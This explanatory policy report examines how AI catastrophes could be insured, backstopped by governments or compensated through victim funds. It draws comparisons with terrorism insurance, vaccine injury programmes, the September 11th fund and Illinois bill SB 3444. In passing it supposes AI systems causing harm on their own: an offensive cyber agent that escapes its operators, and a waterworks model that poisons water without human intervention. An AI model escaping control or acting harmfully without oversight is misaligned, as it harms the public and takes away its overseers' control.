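A fee equal to the expected loss works like a premium charged by an insurer that can observe the firm's care. The firm spends $3 billion on care and pays a $4 billion fee. The government could also leave the firm liable for the first $200 billion and charge only for the rest. The firm would still spend $3 billion on care, but its fee would fall to 0.5% of $600 billion, or $3 billion.

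| Government cover | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Fee | Expected loss left with taxpayers | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Free, above $200 billion | 1 | 1% | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Whole loss, flat fee | 0 | 2% | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Whole loss, fee tracks risk | 3 | 0.5% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Above $200 billion, fee tracks risk | 3 | 0.5% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

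(Money is in billions of dollars a year.)

The last two rows look almost the same, but leaving the firm's own money at risk protects the public when officials measure risk badly and set the wrong fee. Suppose the fee falls by only a fifth of what it should when the firm becomes safer. If the whole loss is covered, the firm spends about $0.8 billion on care, less than it would with no cover. If it remains liable for the first $200 billion, it spends about $1.5 billion.

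### Terrorism insurance

Before the 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers pulled back after the attacks, and terrorism cover was largely unavailable for most of 2002, according to the Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. Some people feared this would harm the wider economy, because lenders often require insurance before they will finance a building. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* notes that some people find the evidence of economic harm inconclusive.

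Trout and colleagues think the withdrawal of insurance made the damage worse. They put the economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for deaths and $42 billion for property. They attribute most of the rest to frightened consumers.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the Treasury reimburses part of what they pay after an attack. Insurers pay nothing for this in advance. The Treasury pays only if it has certified the attack as terrorism, which requires more than $5 million in losses, and if the industry's terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer covers its own losses up to 20% of its annual premiums in the types of insurance included in the programme, and the Treasury pays 80% of its losses above that.

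Suppose an insurer collects $5 billion a year in those premiums and owes its customers $4 billion after an attack:

- Its deductible is 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion.
- Of the other $3 billion, it pays 20%, or $600 million.
- The Treasury pays the remaining $2.4 billion.

The insurer therefore bears $1.6 billion. A larger insurer with $20 billion of premiums and the same loss would get nothing, because its deductible would be $4 billion.

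According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the programme caps combined payments by the government and insurers at $100 billion a year. If losses exceeded the cap, any further payment to policyholders would depend on Congress.

The government later recovers some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance, including policies held by businesses that never bought terrorism cover. The Treasury must collect 140% of the gap between what insurers themselves paid and a figure called the aggregate retention, which for 2025 was about $53.3 billion or the total insured loss, whichever was lower.

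After a $40 billion attack in which insurers bore $25 billion and the Treasury $15 billion, the required surcharge would be

1.4 × ($40 billion − $25 billion) = $21 billion

The government would get back $6 billion more than it had paid. After a $100 billion attack in which insurers bore $45 billion and the Treasury $55 billion, the sum would be

1.4 × ($53.3 billion − $45 billion) = $11.6 billion

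and taxpayers would still be short by about $43 billion. The Treasury may choose to recover that as well, but the extra surcharge cannot exceed 3%. Businesses paid $314.1 billion in the relevant premiums in 2024, so 3% would raise about $9.4 billion a year. TRIA therefore works like an expensive loan after a moderate attack and like a real subsidy after an enormous one.

The federal backstop for terrorism insurance has never been used, because the Treasury has never certified an attack. Between 2003 and 2023, insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums. Cover is now widely available, and between 60% and 80% of businesses buy it, depending on the measure. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the backstop had helped to stabilise the market and that without any loss sharing, insurers would probably limit cover or leave some markets.

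That finding also explains why the programme has been hard to end. Congress meant it to last three years while insurers developed their own solution. It has instead extended the programme four times, gradually making insurers bear more of the loss. The current version expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to renew it for seven years and, from 2029, to raise the certification threshold to $10 million (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*). The Senate passed its own version unanimously on 28 September. The two bills differ, so the chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Insurers wanted an early renewal because they were already negotiating policies that run past 2027.

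TRIA would do little for the victims in the waterworks case. It could not apply to an accidental fault, and the Treasury could certify a criminal's attack as terrorism only if he was trying to coerce the public or the government. The programme excludes homeowners' policies, so it would not cover the $10 billion of damage to homes. The Treasury also reimburses insurers only for what they owe under their policies, which may exclude chemical attacks or contain one of the new generative AI exclusions.

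Congress could create an AI version of the terrorism insurance programme that required insurers to offer the cover they are now excluding. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Cheap cover may encourage a hotel owner to spend less on guards, but the harm to safety is limited because the hotel does not create the terrorist threat. The same terms would be riskier for AI, because a developer decides how much to test the model that may cause the disaster.

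### Rocket launches and hazardous contracts

The United States uses a different order of payment for commercial space launches. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses them, estimates the largest loss to the public that a launch could reasonably cause, ignoring losses with a chance of less than about one in 10 million. The launch company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million.

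If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today, but only if Congress approves the money. The launch company must pay anything above that. After a $6 billion accident, insurers might pay $500 million, taxpayers $4 billion and the company $1.5 billion.

Taxpayers therefore pay before a rich launch company has spent any of its own money. That made some sense in 1988, when Congress was trying to help a small industry compete with government-backed rockets abroad. The same arrangement would be bad policy for a large AI developer, because it would protect the assets whose possible loss gives the company a reason to be careful. An agency also could not calculate the largest reasonable loss from a foundation model as confidently as engineers can model where debris from an exploding rocket will land.

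Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, gives some federal agencies a broader power to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" if doing so would help national defence. The contract must define the risk. The indemnity covers claims by third parties that insurance does not pay, and agencies can grant it without waiting for Congress to set money aside. They have used it for work such as making missile propellants and anthrax vaccine. A contractor can lose the protection if its senior managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct.

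This power could cover some AI work. The Defense Department might ask a developer to build an agent that attacks enemy computer networks, and the developer might refuse unless the government agreed to cover the damage if the agent escaped. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Agencies rarely publish defence contracts in full, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has asked for or received such an indemnity.

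The arrangement is fair for government work in one respect, because the public bears a risk that its own government chose to take. But the law would be a poor basis for a general AI backstop. It covers risks from particular contracts, so it would not cover a chatbot that the contractor also sells to the public. Officials also negotiate each indemnity separately and don't have to charge a fee that rises with the danger.

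### A fee for every training run

Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program is an attempt to supply that fee. He wants the government to indemnify developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, so that the charge falls on the companies that create the risk. The programme would work like this:

1. The law makes developers strictly and exclusively liable for the disasters it covers. Any developer training a model above a set level of "effective compute" must join. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the training methods are.
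2. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. Every year or so, the government asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The experts include the developers' own staff, but most should be independent.
4. The government combines the answers with its estimates of harm to set a scale of fees for the coming period. A developer pays a fee for each training run, and only developers that took part in the latest survey may train a new frontier model.
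5. The fees help pay for safety research.

If the survey put the yearly chance of the $800 billion disaster at 0.5%, for example, a fair annual charge would be $4 billion.

The survey has an obvious difficulty. Normally, a forecaster's reputation suffers if her predictions fail, but nobody can wait for several AI catastrophes to see which experts were right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives her own answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then scores

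log(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted would give it)

and the expert earns further points for predicting other people's answers well. The government pays according to the score.

Suppose experts choose among three ranges for the chance of a disaster. They predict that 60% will say "below 0.1%", 25% will say "0.1% to 1%" and 15% will say "above 1%". The actual shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The highest range was twice as popular as predicted, so it scores log 2, or about 0.69. The lowest range scores log(40/60), or about −0.41, even though it was the most common answer.

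Experts expect to score best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who privately believes the chance is above 1% has probably seen evidence that persuaded some of her colleagues too. She expects that answer to be more common than people who disagree with her will predict, so she expects it to score best. This works only if she thinks most other people are answering honestly.

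Developers have a strong reason not to answer honestly. In the worked example, reducing the survey's estimate from 0.5% to 0.4% would save the firm $800 million a year. The government could offer even larger rewards for honesty, but that would be expensive. Trout's better suggestion is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to give low estimates for each other, but each would be tempted to break the agreement because giving high estimates would raise its competitors' fees.

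That temptation could also lead a developer to lie by exaggerating the danger of everyone else's models. Trout relies on the independent majority to outweigh such answers, and on heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. He would also forbid participants from surveying experts just before the official survey, because they could then predict the answers without relying on their own knowledge. Even with these measures, a small group of experts who read the same forecasts and attend the same conferences could settle on a familiar number without colluding.

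The survey method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong because nobody has seen the kind of disaster they are judging. If their estimates for the $800 billion disaster ranged from 0.05% to 5%, the fair fee could be anywhere from $400 million to $40 billion. Trout says that existing studies of the method fit the theory but that the method needs more testing. If the government ran the survey for several years before charging anyone, it would at least learn how much the answers vary.

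The more basic flaw in the fee formula is that it mostly measures size, as Friedman's formula for sharing losses does. Trout criticises nuclear indemnity fees for depending only on a plant's power output, yet recommends basing his own fee on effective compute. For a model of a given size, the fee is the same however much the developer spends on safeguards, so it gives the developer no reason to spend more. It would still discourage developers from training very large models.

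Trout mentions individualised fees but does not explain how experts would compare companies' safeguards. The fee would restore the $3 billion of care only if the survey had independent experts assess each developer's model separately. They could do this only with access to test results and security audits. The programme would then need some of the inspections that Trout hopes the survey would make less necessary.

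The research fund is also unusual. Under a method called quadratic financing, developers choose which safety projects to support, and the government adds more to projects with many supporters. The total a project receives is

(√contribution 1 + √contribution 2 + …)²

If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that is useful to the whole industry. But a developer could cheat by sending its $5 million through five companies that looked independent, and so collect the $20 million.

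Money spent on research is not available to victims. Even if the government saved the entire $4 billion annual fee, it would take 200 years to accumulate $800 billion, ignoring interest. After a disaster, the government would therefore have to borrow most of the money at taxpayers' expense, though the research might make a second disaster less likely.

Trout acknowledges that the state cannot pay for an existential catastrophe either. The fee could still make developers more careful, because they pay it before anything goes wrong. He says one could see the scheme as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others. In the case of extinction, the fee could work only as a tax, since no one would be left to compensate.

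Setting that tax would be nearly impossible. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. A 1 in 100,000 chance of this would justify a tax of $800 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance a tax of $8 billion. Experts disagree about whether the chance is above 1% or practically zero, so they cannot settle which tax is right. If the government believed the higher risk estimates, it would do better to forbid the training run than to impose a tax that nobody could pay.

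### The argument over an AI backstop

The most developed case for a backstop in 2026 comes from Trout and colleagues. They would have developers, a mutual and private investors bear the first layers of an AI catastrophe and the government cover the excess. Insurers would then know the most they could lose, which might persuade them to sell cover at all. The American nuclear system is their main model, although Congress has never promised to pay the top layer of a nuclear accident, only to consider it. They point out that the nuclear programme has earned the government a modest profit, but a profit means little when no accident has been large enough to test the promise. (Employees of insurance companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors, whose names do not imply that they endorse every claim.)

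In a related campaign, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the Treasury in May that Congress should create a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk (FDD, 2026). It argued that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk because acts of terrorism are probably a small part of the cyber losses that companies want to insure. The Treasury's 2026 report on terrorism insurance estimates what several large cyber events would cost, including a ransomware attack on a widely used type of operating system. Like a fault in a popular foundation model, such an attack would cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. A cyber programme might therefore cover some AI disasters without mentioning AI, depending on how Congress defined a cyber event.

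Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that public money should underwrite private technological risk where the technology does not clearly provide a public good. Vaccines provide one because they also protect people who never take them, and low-carbon power does because limiting climate change benefits everyone. Some uses of AI, such as finding new drugs, could meet a similar test. An advertising assistant would not, but the same foundation model may serve both uses, so a government could not easily limit the subsidy to those that meet the test. Charging developers a fee that covers the expected loss would address much of this objection, because they would then be buying the cover, but nobody yet knows how large the fee should be.

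Trout and colleagues suggest that, in exchange for covering the excess, the government could require security measures and public disclosure, and charge premiums that could pay for programmes to manage the disruption AI causes. They also suggest that the government share with private insurers summary results from classified tests of what models can do, such as whether one could help someone build a biological weapon. Insurers cannot run those tests themselves, but could use the results to decide what to charge.

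These demands would have little force if the backstop were voluntary. The biggest technology companies already build AI without one, so they could refuse the conditions. The developers most eager to join might be those with the fewest assets and the weakest safeguards. Trout's programme avoids this by making membership compulsory. He also wants an expiry date, so that private companies take on more of the risk as they learn to manage it. But the four extensions of TRIA suggest that insurers and their customers would lobby hard to keep any cover they relied on.

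Congress would also have to decide what happens when a developer breaks the conditions. The space-launch law bars payment for harm caused by the launch company's wilful misconduct, and indemnities under Public Law 85-804 have a similar exception. Those rules deny protection to a company that deserves to lose it, but victims need the money whether or not the developer was reckless. A backstop could pay victims in either case and let the government sue a reckless developer afterwards. If the developer had already spent everything it owned on the first claims, the government would recover nothing, so the penalties would have to come before the accident, through higher fees or a ban on further training.

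## Would a compensation scheme serve victims better than the courts?

A compensation scheme would probably pay people injured in an AI catastrophe sooner and more reliably than the courts, as long as its rules on proof were generous. Those rules strongly affect how many claims succeed. One American scheme has accepted tens of thousands of claims, while another has rejected 98% of those it has decided.

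An indemnity covers a developer's legal liability, so victims get nothing from it until the developer loses in court or settles. If the developer wins the waterworks case because nobody can prove it was careless, a government that indemnified it owes nothing. A compensation scheme pays victims directly when they make a valid claim, and they don't have to show that anyone was at fault. Some schemes take away the right to sue in return, while others let victims choose between the payment and a lawsuit.

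### Four schemes

Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for it. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains, victims generally have to apply to the programme before they can sue. They can then turn down the award and go to court, but the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects. By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 of the 26,670 petitions it had decided and paid about $5.6 billion, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). (HRSA is the federal health agency that helps run it.)

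A different law, the PREP Act of 2005, covers vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies. It protects manufacturers, distributors and health workers from almost all lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct. People injured by these products, including COVID-19 vaccines, can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which Congress funds. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found only 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

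The law that rescued the airlines in September 2001 also set up the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. Claimants gave up the right to sue anyone over the attacks except those who knowingly took part in them. The original fund paid $7.049 billion to 5,560 claimants (Szymendera, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, 2024). Congress reopened it in 2011 for people who fell ill after working or living near the crash sites. Since then it has awarded another $18.38 billion (September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, *VCF Program Statistics*, 2026).

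The fourth scheme arose because manufacturers wanted governments to indemnify them for COVID-19 vaccines supplied to poorer countries through COVAX, an international programme. *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme*, by Gavi, a vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, describes the fear that this exposure would strain health budgets and delay vaccination. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore set up a donor-funded scheme for 92 low- and middle-income economies. It offered a lump sum in "full and final settlement", according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021), so each acceptance left governments with one less potential lawsuit to pay for.

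| | VICP | CICP | September 11th fund | COVAX scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Lasting or serious injury from a listed vaccine | Serious injury from an emergency product | Physical harm from the attacks or the debris | Permanent impairment or death after a COVAX vaccine |
| Proof of cause | Listed injury within a set time, or more likely than not | Listed injury, or "compelling" evidence | Listed illness and enough exposure | Medical evidence linking the harm to the vaccine |
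| Payment for a death | $250,000, plus certain expenses | Up to $448,575 (2025 figure) | About $2 million on average in the original fund | Lump sum |
| Source of money | Tax per dose | Congress | Congress | Donors, partly through insurance |
| Speed | 2 to 3 years | 46% of all claims still undecided | Over a year | No clear public figure |
| Right to sue | Open to those who reject the award | Wilful misconduct only | Given up | Given up on accepting payment |

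Public totals for COVAX claims and payments are hard to find, so it is unclear how well that scheme worked for victims. Its insurance covered up to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *150 million made available for covid 19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*. COVAX hoped to send the countries the scheme covered up to 1.7 billion doses in 2021, which would put the cover at about 9 cents a dose.

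### Why one scheme rejected nearly everyone

CICP has paid very little. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* puts its payments at nearly $6.5 million by June 2024, including only $419,000 for injuries from COVID-19 products. The programme had turned down 7,855 people by June 2026, most of them before anyone weighed the medical evidence, because they had not supplied the required medical records (3,081) or had missed the deadline (2,673). Only 1,682 were turned down because they could not prove the cause or had no covered injury.

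The deadline is usually one year after the dose, even if symptoms appear later or doctors take months to explain them. VICP allows three years from the first symptom of an injury. The September 11th fund generally gives people two years to register from when they knew, or should have known, that their illness was related to the attacks.

VICP also pays claimants' reasonable legal fees, even if they lose, provided they had a reasonable basis for the claim and brought it in good faith. CICP pays no legal fees. Lawyers can collect the missing records and discourage hopeless claims, so VICP's higher success rate may partly reflect stronger claims.

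The vaccine programme pays for lawyers, but claimants have still received about 89% of what its trust fund has paid out since 1988. Lawyers and other legal costs have taken the rest. In the survey of ordinary American lawsuits that Shavell cites, victims received 42%. This comparison slightly overstates the programme's advantage, because Congress pays separately for the officials who decide the claims and for the government's lawyers.

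The biggest legal difference is in what claimants must prove. If an injury listed in VICP's table appears within the stated time after a vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counts about 85% of petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 as compensated.

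The government could have issued a similar table for COVID-19 vaccines under CICP but never did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025). Each claimant therefore needs "compelling" medical and scientific evidence that the product directly caused the injury, which is hard to find for a rare side effect of a new vaccine. Even among claims that met the paperwork requirements, only about 8% succeeded.

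The September 11th fund decides eligibility by exposure as well as by a list of illnesses. Someone who did search and rescue work at the World Trade Center in the first four days normally qualifies after four hours there. Someone who only passed through Lower Manhattan in the same period, and was not caught in the dust cloud, needs 20 hours. The list has included more than 60 types of cancer since 2012. By July 2026 the fund had found 77,973 claims eligible, with 2,761 still denied on their merits and 15,377 on procedural grounds.

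A scheme with a presumption like this inevitably pays some people whose illness had another cause, because doctors usually can't tell what caused a particular cancer. VICP accepts a similar risk, since about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was to blame.

A right of appeal to the courts seems to matter less than one might expect. CICP rejects almost everyone who applies and the September 11th fund pays most applicants, although neither allows such an appeal.

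Whoever writes the list of injuries has a lot of power. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration issued a rule removing shoulder injuries from VICP's table, and the Biden administration rescinded it. More recently, news reports have speculated that the health secretary might try to add autism. VICP dismissed thousands of autism claims after test cases failed, and accepting such claims now could exhaust its trust fund. An AI fund would need similar lists, and it would be safer for an independent panel to write them than a minister.

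### Who could claim from an AI fund?

Legal scholars have shown more interest in the idea of an AI compensation scheme than in designing one. Tran reports considerable support among scholars for paying victims of AI without proof of fault, but much less for having the state cover the whole cost, except mainly where the government helped create the risk, such as by deploying the AI. Tran's 2026 paper discusses what a global system would need but deliberately proposes no specific fund. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a compensation fund for robot damage that insurance did not cover.

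An AI fund would have to decide which disasters it covers. Congress set up the September 11th fund after one known event, whereas vaccine programmes cover products in everyday use. For AI, an independent board could declare a disaster and specify where and when it happened. In the waterworks case, the board would decide once whether a model had contributed, because otherwise thousands of residents might each have to prove it by explaining how a foundation model works. Each resident would then have to show only that she had used the contaminated water during the specified week and had a listed illness.

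The board would also need a standard of proof. The September 11th fund covers an illness if exposure is "substantially likely to be a significant factor" in causing, contributing to or aggravating it. An AI law could apply a similar standard to a model's role in a disaster. If a developer had destroyed its logs, the board could presume that the model had contributed.

This approach would help victims of a criminal who used a downloaded model. Because the whole industry would pay the levy, the board could compensate them without identifying the model's developer. But the board would still have to establish that the criminal had used an AI model, and he might have left no record of doing so.

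Some people would see a scheme that covers only AI disasters as unfair. If a criminal poisoned one town's water with help from AI and another town's without it, only the first town's residents could claim. A similar complaint arose after the government set up a fund for victims of September 11th, because victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had no such fund. The government could instead compensate victims of every large disaster, but then it would be hard to justify charging only AI companies.

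A scheme's designers must also decide which losses to cover. All four schemes pay for bodily harm, in some cases including medical costs or lost earnings, but not for damaged homes or lost trade. A fund with the same coverage would exclude $20 billion of the $50 billion waterworks loss. The international tanker fund covers lost trade, but after the *Erika* spill it could at first pay only half of each claim.

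An AI fund could avoid that problem by paying for injuries first, homes second and business losses last. If it had $35 billion for the waterworks disaster, it could cover all $30 billion of injuries and half the $10 billion of damage to homes. Businesses would get nothing from the fund, though they could still sue.

The size of individual awards matters just as much. Compensating for a thousand deaths would cost $250 million at VICP's fixed rate, about $2 billion at the average award of the original September 11th fund (Insurance Journal, 2004), and $10 billion at the $10 million that American regulators put on a life. A legislature that chose the lowest figure could promise to compensate everyone and still leave families with most of their loss.

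### Who would pay into it?

If AI companies had revenue of $200 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $2 billion a year. Without borrowing or interest, the fund would take 25 years to reach $50 billion. It would take ten years if revenue grew by 20% a year, but the disaster might happen in the first year.

In that case the fund would have $2 billion and need to borrow $48 billion. At 4%, interest for the next year would be $1.92 billion, almost the whole levy. If revenue stayed at $200 billion, repaying the loan would take about 82 years. Raising the levy to 3% would cut this to about ten years. If the disaster also halved the industry's revenue, repayment would take 26 years even with a 3% levy.

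A levy can fund the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) because vaccine injuries happen steadily and in small numbers. The program pays out about $200 million a year, and its trust fund held more than $4.6 billion in September 2024. An AI levy could similarly cover frequent, moderate accidents. After a catastrophe, it would mainly be used to repay a government loan, so taxpayers would bear the risk that the levy raised too little.

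Nobody could be sure that $50 billion was enough either. In 2011, Congress limited the reopened September 11th fund to $2.775 billion, less than a sixth of what the fund has since awarded. The fund ran short and reduced some awards, but Congress removed the limit and restored them in 2019. New claims are still arriving almost 25 years after the attacks. They rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

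A legislature could base the levy on revenue, computing power or use:

- A levy on developers' revenue is easy to collect, but a developer that gives away its weights might pay nothing.
- A levy on training compute would reach large open-weight models. It would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train.
- A levy on deployers could charge more for an agent that controls a waterworks than for one that writes advertisements. The government would have to collect it from thousands of companies and check what each one used its models for.

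A practical compromise would charge developers based on their revenue and training compute, and add a surcharge for a few dangerous uses. The surcharge should depend on safeguards as well as size.

VICP shows that a levy can be badly matched to risk even when there is plenty of data. The 75 cents applies to each disease a dose prevents (HRSA, 2025), so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25 a dose, three times as much as a flu vaccine. But among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about three people per million doses of flu vaccine and about one per million doses of the combined vaccine.

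An AI fund could do more for safety by recovering money from careless developers. If the fund replaced all lawsuits and couldn't recover anything from the firm in the earlier worked example, the firm would spend nothing on care, as it would with flat-fee government cover. The firm would go back to spending $1 billion on care if the fund could recover everything it owned after any disaster it caused.

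If the fund could recover money only from careless developers, it would still have to prove carelessness, but victims would be paid before that dispute was settled. Unlike most victims, the fund could also afford experts to study the developer's records.

Letting the fund recover its payments from the developer could hurt victims if the fund competed with them for the same money. Suppose a developer collapses with $10 billion left, and the fund has paid for injuries but not for damaged homes. If the fund collects the whole $10 billion, the homeowners get nothing. The law should therefore require the developer's remaining money to cover victims' unpaid losses before it reimburses the fund.

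The scheme should also let people see their award before they give up the right to sue, as the VICP does. Most would probably take the money. About 97% of families who lost someone on September 11th chose the compensation fund over a lawsuit, although the law limited what they could win in court. A family with an unusually large loss could still sue a developer that could pay.

### Victims in other countries

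Many victims of an AI disaster might live outside the developer's country. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm happened, but a foreign company may still not appear in court or pay. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Patients who received dangerous advice could probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether they could hold the American developer responsible.

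If the victims won in their own country's courts, they might still have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Most American states will enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave the company a fair hearing, though the company can dispute both points. Suing in the United States from the start might also fail. After the Bhopal gas leak, an American court sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide back to India.

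A national fund might still exclude victims in other countries. If an American levy applied to developers' worldwide revenue, customers in Kenya or Brazil would help pay for it through higher prices. Excluding victims in those countries would be hard to defend, but Congress might be reluctant to borrow tens of billions of dollars to compensate people abroad.

COVAX shows that one international body can pay claims in countries with very different courts. According to Gavi, donors also covered the cost of taking on liability so that vaccines could reach people in humanitarian crises. But governments had a strong reason to cooperate, because manufacturers wanted protection before they would supply vaccines that everyone needed at once. AI developers can sell access over the internet without asking each country to sign an indemnity, so an international AI fund would need to give governments some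 other reason to cooperate.

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage is a permanent arrangement for nuclear accidents. It requires each member country to have its own compensation system, comparable to the Price-Anderson Act. If the damage exceeds what that system provides, all the members contribute extra money, mostly according to their nuclear capacity. The convention reserves half of this money for victims outside the country where the accident happened. That country's courts normally hear all the claims, and other members must recognise their judgments.

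An AI convention could not simply copy the rule on courts. A reactor accident happens in an obvious place, but an AI accident might involve a developer in California, servers in Ireland and a waterworks in Kenya. The fairest rule would let the Kenyan victims sue in Kenya and require every other member country to enforce the judgment. Developers would then face courts in many countries after a single fault and would probably ask for a liability cap in return.

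Sharing the cost might be even harder. Countries adopted the nuclear convention in 1997, but it came into force only in 2015. A 2007 American law requires nuclear suppliers to pay the United States' share, but in February 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide it among them. If an AI convention charged countries by their computing power, most of the money would come from the United States and China. If only one of them joined, its developers would pay a levy that their main foreign competitors avoided.

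## Should a developer that meets safety standards be released from liability?

A developer that meets a demanding safety standard could fairly get some legal protection in return. But a complete release would leave victims unpaid unless a fund or an insurer paid instead. Vaccine manufacturers have something close to a complete release, but people who can't sue them can apply to a public programme for compensation. Most proposals to release AI developers include no such programme.

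Lawyers call this bargain a safe harbour. A statute requires developers to take certain steps, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an audit. If a developer that has taken them causes harm, the victims lose the right to sue it or have to prove more. In the waterworks case, a rich developer might owe American victims $44 billion. If a safe harbour released it, the victims could still sue the waterworks and the dosing company, which has a $5 million insurance policy. They would bear nearly all the rest of the loss themselves, while the developer kept money that could have compensated them.

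### Immunity for publishing a plan

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, better known as SB 3444. It would have protected any developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. The protection applied to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways:

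- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The report had to summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments and what it had done about them.

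Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer whose engineers carelessly misread a test would therefore keep its protection, even if the mistake killed thousands of people.

The bill did not set a minimum level of safety. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, the level of risk at which it might act and its defences against theft of the model, but the developer could choose all of these. The developer had to state whether outsiders would check its work, but it could say that they would not. It could also black out trade secrets. The protocol had to describe how the developer would watch for harm after release, but the bill required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a developer that stopped monitoring the week after launch would apparently have kept its immunity.

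Some developers would not have needed to publish anything new. The bill waived both documents if the developer didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between a new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU code in 2025, so they might have gained immunity in Illinois through work they were already doing.

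The thresholds would have produced strange results. A careless developer whose model injured nobody could owe the full amount for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion. The developer would therefore want to prove in court that the damage was larger than the victims claimed.

The developer could also be safer from lawsuits when nobody supervises its model. If the waterworks model poisoned the water on its own, the immunity would probably apply, because careless pollution of a river can be a crime. But if an employee had approved each change in the dose, the developer might lose its immunity and face an ordinary negligence claim.

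### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, and Anthropic came out against it in April. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic lobbyist who called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". An OpenAI spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

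Legal scholars criticized the bill harshly. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". His opposition was predictable, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, but the text supports his complaint that the bill required very little of developers in return for near-total protection.

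In May, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that the company had said nothing about the immunity. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which published the testimony, points out that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The immunity was also the bill's first operative provision, so it is hard to see how a company could support the bill's approach without having a view on the immunity.

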